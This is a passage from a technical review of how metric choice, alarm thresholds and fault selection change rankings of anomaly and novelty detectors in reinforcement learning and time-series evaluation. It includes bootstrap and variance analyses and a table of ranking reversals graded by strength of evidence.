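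The two studies used different environments and policies as well as different thresholds. The benchmark's reported delays imply that PEDM took about 233 steps on average to detect sensor noise, missing readings, shuffled readings, a shifted observation distribution and a stuck engine. The follow-up's main comparison used four of these five faults, but it included weak versions of them and mostly longer episodes, both of which would tend to lengthen the average delay. The change in threshold therefore probably explains most of the drop from 233 steps to 12.5.

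The lower threshold causes more false alarms. The OOD-RL-Bench paper doesn't report clean alarm rates, so some of the short delays it reports may come from detectors that raise alarms often. For the main-engine fault, CUSUM had the shortest average delay, 145.9 steps, but its matched-time AUROC was 0.470. Its scores tended to be slightly lower with the fault than without it, so its alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

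The delay ranking fairly describes the detectors at the thresholds they used, but it isn't a good reason to reject PEDM if the user can choose a different threshold.

### ACTI and its forward-only version

The follow-up also compares ACTI with ACTI-Forward, the version without the backward model. Mittag and colleagues chose this comparison before they saw any detector's results, so they could not have picked it because the results looked interesting. The table shows ACTI's result minus ACTI-Forward's, with p-values adjusted for multiple comparisons.

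| Measure | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | −0.002 | −0.004 to 0.001 | 0.42 |
| AUPRC | −0.004 | −0.005 to −0.002 | 0.008 |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | +0.006 | 0.000 to 0.011 | 0.29 |
| Delay (steps) | +2.2 | 1.4 to 3.2 | 0.00003 |

ACTI-Forward is slightly ahead on all four measures, so there is no reversal. The differences in AUPRC and delay are significant, and the other two are not. These results don't conflict, because all four are compatible with a small advantage for ACTI-Forward.

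Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward, but they point out that a non-significant difference in AUROC doesn't prove that the two detectors are equal. Still, the interval makes it unlikely that the backward model adds more than about 0.001 to AUROC. They suggest two reasons why it doesn't help. Calibration at each time step may already remove the difficulty that the backward model was supposed to cancel out, and the two models may make similar errors because they learn from the same transitions.

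### Changing the faults in the average

The choice of faults can reverse a ranking even when the measure stays the same. In LunarLander, the follow-up's main comparison averages AUROC over four faults, and the rolling time-series features detector leads PEDM by 0.913 to 0.885. An appendix adds four faults in the same environment: shuffled readings, delayed observations and two changes to the physics. When AUROC is averaged over all eight, PEDM leads by 0.841 to 0.811.

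The largest gap is for delayed observations, where PEDM has an AUROC of 0.733 and the detector that uses rolling time-series features has 0.514. An overall average therefore depends on how many faults of each kind the tester includes. An operator who expects mainly one kind of fault should look at the results for that kind.

### Evidence from time series

Research on anomaly detection in recorded time series has compared evaluation measures on a larger scale, and the results show how easily detector rankings can change. The size of these changes may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because no agent acts in the recordings and the anomalies are usually short events within a long normal record.

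*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested measures that replaced point adjustment, an older protocol that credits a detector with a whole event if it flags any point in it. The ranking comparison used six detectors on 250 series, each with one anomaly. Tau between two measures averaged 0.684 per series, equivalent to two or three reversed detector pairs out of 15.

First place was much less stable. The top detector differed between measures on 84% of series for the full set of replacement measures, and on 63% for the smaller set that Lyu recommends. Larger sets tend to produce higher percentages because a change is counted if even one measure ranks a different detector first. Lyu describes these figures as only indicative because the study had just six detectors, and concludes that the study doesn't establish a general reordering.

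In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a measure called volume under the surface (VUS). It gives partial credit for high scores just before or after an event, and averages the area under the precision-recall curve over all tolerances from 0 to $L$ steps. The table gives the ranks of five of their 32 detectors on 870 series.

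| Detector | $L=2$ | $L=16$ | $L=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chronos | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| CNN | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| MOMENT_FT | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| MOMENT_ZS | 15 | 13 | 2 |

Over all 32 detectors, tau between the rankings at $L=16$ and $L=128$ is 0.54, so about 23% of pairs of detectors switch order. A wide tolerance favors detectors whose scores rise broadly around an event over those that respond sharply. It also raises the average VUS of a random score, from 0.03 with no tolerance to 0.16 at $L=128$.

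Sylligardos and colleagues therefore propose AutoVUS, which chooses a tolerance for each event and detector and subtracts the score expected by chance. It ranks TimesFM first and MOMENT_FT fifth. They don't give intervals for the ranks, but TimesFM's move from 13th to first over 870 series is unlikely to be noise alone. Novelty tests need such a tolerance less, because the tester knows exactly when the perturbation began.

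### When a reversal is real

A reversal is real if detector A is better than detector B on one measure, B is better than A on the other, and both differences are too large to be chance. The evaluator therefore needs an interval for each difference. Separate intervals for the two detectors can be misleading, as these invented AUROCs show:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
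| B | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Each detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of more than 0.12 across episodes, so separate intervals for the two detectors would overlap heavily. But A is better in every episode, and the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.016, because some episodes are hard for both detectors and subtracting one AUROC from the other removes that shared difficulty.

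A paired bootstrap keeps this advantage. For a test with 20 episodes, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 episodes at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep both detectors' scores, and the clean twin's, together with each episode.
2. Calculate the difference between the detectors on both measures.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences for each measure.

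If one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below it, the reversal is unlikely to be due to the choice of episodes.

Comparing many detectors makes chance findings more likely. With eight equally good detectors, the 28 pairwise tests at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average. Evaluators can correct for this, or name a few comparisons in advance, as Mittag and colleagues did in the follow-up.

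A simple way to check a whole ranking for noise is to split the episodes into two halves, rank the detectors on each half with the same measure, and count the reversed pairs. Those reversals can only come from noise. If ranking the full set with two different measures produces no more reversals than this, there is little evidence that the measures really disagree. The check is somewhat too strict, because the halves are noisier than the full set.

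### Why policies matter more than episodes

Resampling episodes shows what might happen with other runs of the same policy. It can't show what would happen with a newly trained policy, which might fly differently and give the detectors different clean data to learn from. If the difference between two detectors varies between policies with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and between episodes of one policy with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, then the average over $P$ policies with $n$ episodes each has variance

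$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Pn}$$

With one policy, the first term stays at $\sigma_p^2$ however many episodes the evaluator runs.

OOD-RL-Bench is limited because it has only one policy. Mittag and colleagues compute the follow-up's intervals by resampling whole policies. To test significance, they take each policy's difference between the two detectors, flip the signs at random, and check how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. This works because, if the two detectors were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative.

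The follow-up's intervals for LunarLander imply that AUROC varies between policies with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for PEDM, 0.03 for the rolling time-series features detector and 0.07 for CUSUM. A detector's lead of a few hundredths with one policy might therefore disappear with another.

The best-supported reversal in reinforcement learning is between PEDM and DEXTER in this study, because their intervals don't overlap on either measure. PEDM has the higher AUROC (0.914 to 0.921, against 0.900 to 0.910 for DEXTER), but DEXTER has the lower, and therefore better, false-positive rate at 95% recall (0.197 to 0.214, against 0.215 to 0.225 for PEDM). The reversal is possible because the false-positive rate depends on how the lowest-scoring 5% of perturbed steps compare with clean ones, whereas AUROC depends on all the perturbed steps.

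Choosing the best of several attempts adds another source of error. Lyu gave series random scores unrelated to the anomaly. A single attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of series, but the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. For AUPRC, the share of series rose only from 2% to 8%, because AUPRC's chance level was the proportion of anomalies, which had a median of 0.34%. AUPRC would protect much less against this error in OOD-RL-Bench, where that proportion is 50% or higher. Averaging over all trained policies or random seeds avoids the problem.

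### How large a gap twenty episodes can resolve

Mittag and colleagues print standard deviations only for the null AUROC (0.117 to 0.257). These give a rough idea of the precision of the matched-time results if those vary by a similar amount. Suppose two detectors both have standard deviation $s$, and their AUROCs have correlation $\rho$ across episodes. With 20 episodes, the 95% interval for the difference extends on each side by about

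$$2.09\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{20}}$$

| Correlation between detectors | $s=0.117$ | $s=0.257$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.077 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.120 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | 0.076 |

For a single fault, 20 episodes can therefore resolve gaps of roughly 0.04 to 0.17. The true gap must be about 1.4 times as large for a test to detect it four times out of five. These estimates are too large for easy faults, because an AUROC that averages 0.999 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.03.

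PEDM leads the rolling time-series features detector by an average of 0.035 AUROC over nine faults. Using each detector's own null standard deviation and assuming no correlation between the two detectors, the noise margin for a single fault is about 0.10. For the nine-fault average, the margin falls to 0.034 if the noise is independent from fault to fault, and by less if it isn't. The lead is therefore at the limit of what the test can resolve, even before accounting for variation between policies.

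The differences in delay are much clearer. A delay between 0 and 334 steps can't have a standard deviation above 167, so the margin for two uncorrelated detectors is at most about 110 steps. The rolling time-series features detector leads PEDM by 223 steps, so it almost certainly raises alarms sooner with the thresholds used.

The reversal between Mahalanobis distance and PEDM is more convincing. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC 0.225 lower than PEDM's, compared with a margin of about 0.12, but its delay is 163 steps shorter. Both gaps exceed their margins, so this reversal is probably real for this policy and these thresholds.

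Much smaller gaps require much more data. With a standard deviation of 0.117, telling a difference of 0.010 from noise would take about 1,050 episodes if the two detectors were uncorrelated, or about 210 if their correlation were 0.8.

### Reversals by field and strength of evidence

Many of the invented examples also contain reversals, but they show only that reversals can happen. The table includes one, which compares single steps with episode maxima, because no measured reversal in reinforcement learning covers that comparison.

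| What changed | Who overtook whom | Field | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC to false-positive rate at 95% recall | DEXTER overtook PEDM | Reinforcement learning | Strong: 60 policies, no overlap between intervals |
| AUROC to delay | All seven other detectors overtook PEDM in OOD-RL-Bench | Reinforcement learning | Strong for Mahalanobis distance, unclear for time-series features; one policy, and probably due mostly to the threshold |
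| AUROC to alarm time | DEXTER+C overtook PEDM+C in four of 20 settings | Reinforcement learning | Moderate: large gaps, but no measured false-alarm rates |
| Four faults to eight | PEDM overtook time-series features in LunarLander | Reinforcement learning | Moderate: ten policies, but no interval for the difference |
| AUROC to delay | PP-Mare overtook the inequality-based detector in two games | Reinforcement learning | Weak: the AUROC and the alarm use different outputs |
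| AUROC to AUPRC | DEXTER+C overtook DEXTER | Reinforcement learning | Weak: AUROC intervals overlap |
| AUROC to AUPRC | CUSUM overtook Lyapunov divergence | Reinforcement learning | Weak: both near chance, one policy |
| AUROC to false-positive rate at 95% recall | Lyapunov divergence overtook Mahalanobis distance | Reinforcement learning | Very weak: false-positive rates differ by 0.001 |
| Best trial to mean of trials | An ensemble overtook MC DropConnect in Pong | Reinforcement learning | Very weak: gaps smaller than the spread between trials |
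| Pre-onset to matched-time negatives | Kernel density overtook Lyapunov divergence | Reinforcement learning | Estimated from incomplete results |
| Single steps to episode maximum | A detector with one spike overtook one with a small, lasting rise | Reinforcement learning, invented scores | Arithmetic only |
| Pooled to within-video AUROC | 78 of 180 pairs reversed; for example, CLIP-TSA overtook S3R | Video | Strong for the overall pattern, weak for individual pairs |
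| Tolerance of 2 to 128 steps | MOMENT_FT overtook TimesFM | Time series | Moderate: 870 series, but no intervals |
| One measure to another | First place changed on 63% or 84% of series, depending on the set of measures | Time series | Indicative: six detectors |
| Largest to average score | A new monitor overtook the baseline on the stove task | Robot failure | Weak: 19 attempts |
| Early to late planning steps | Noise in internal activity overtook the reworded instruction | Robot failure | Weak: one policy in one altered setting |
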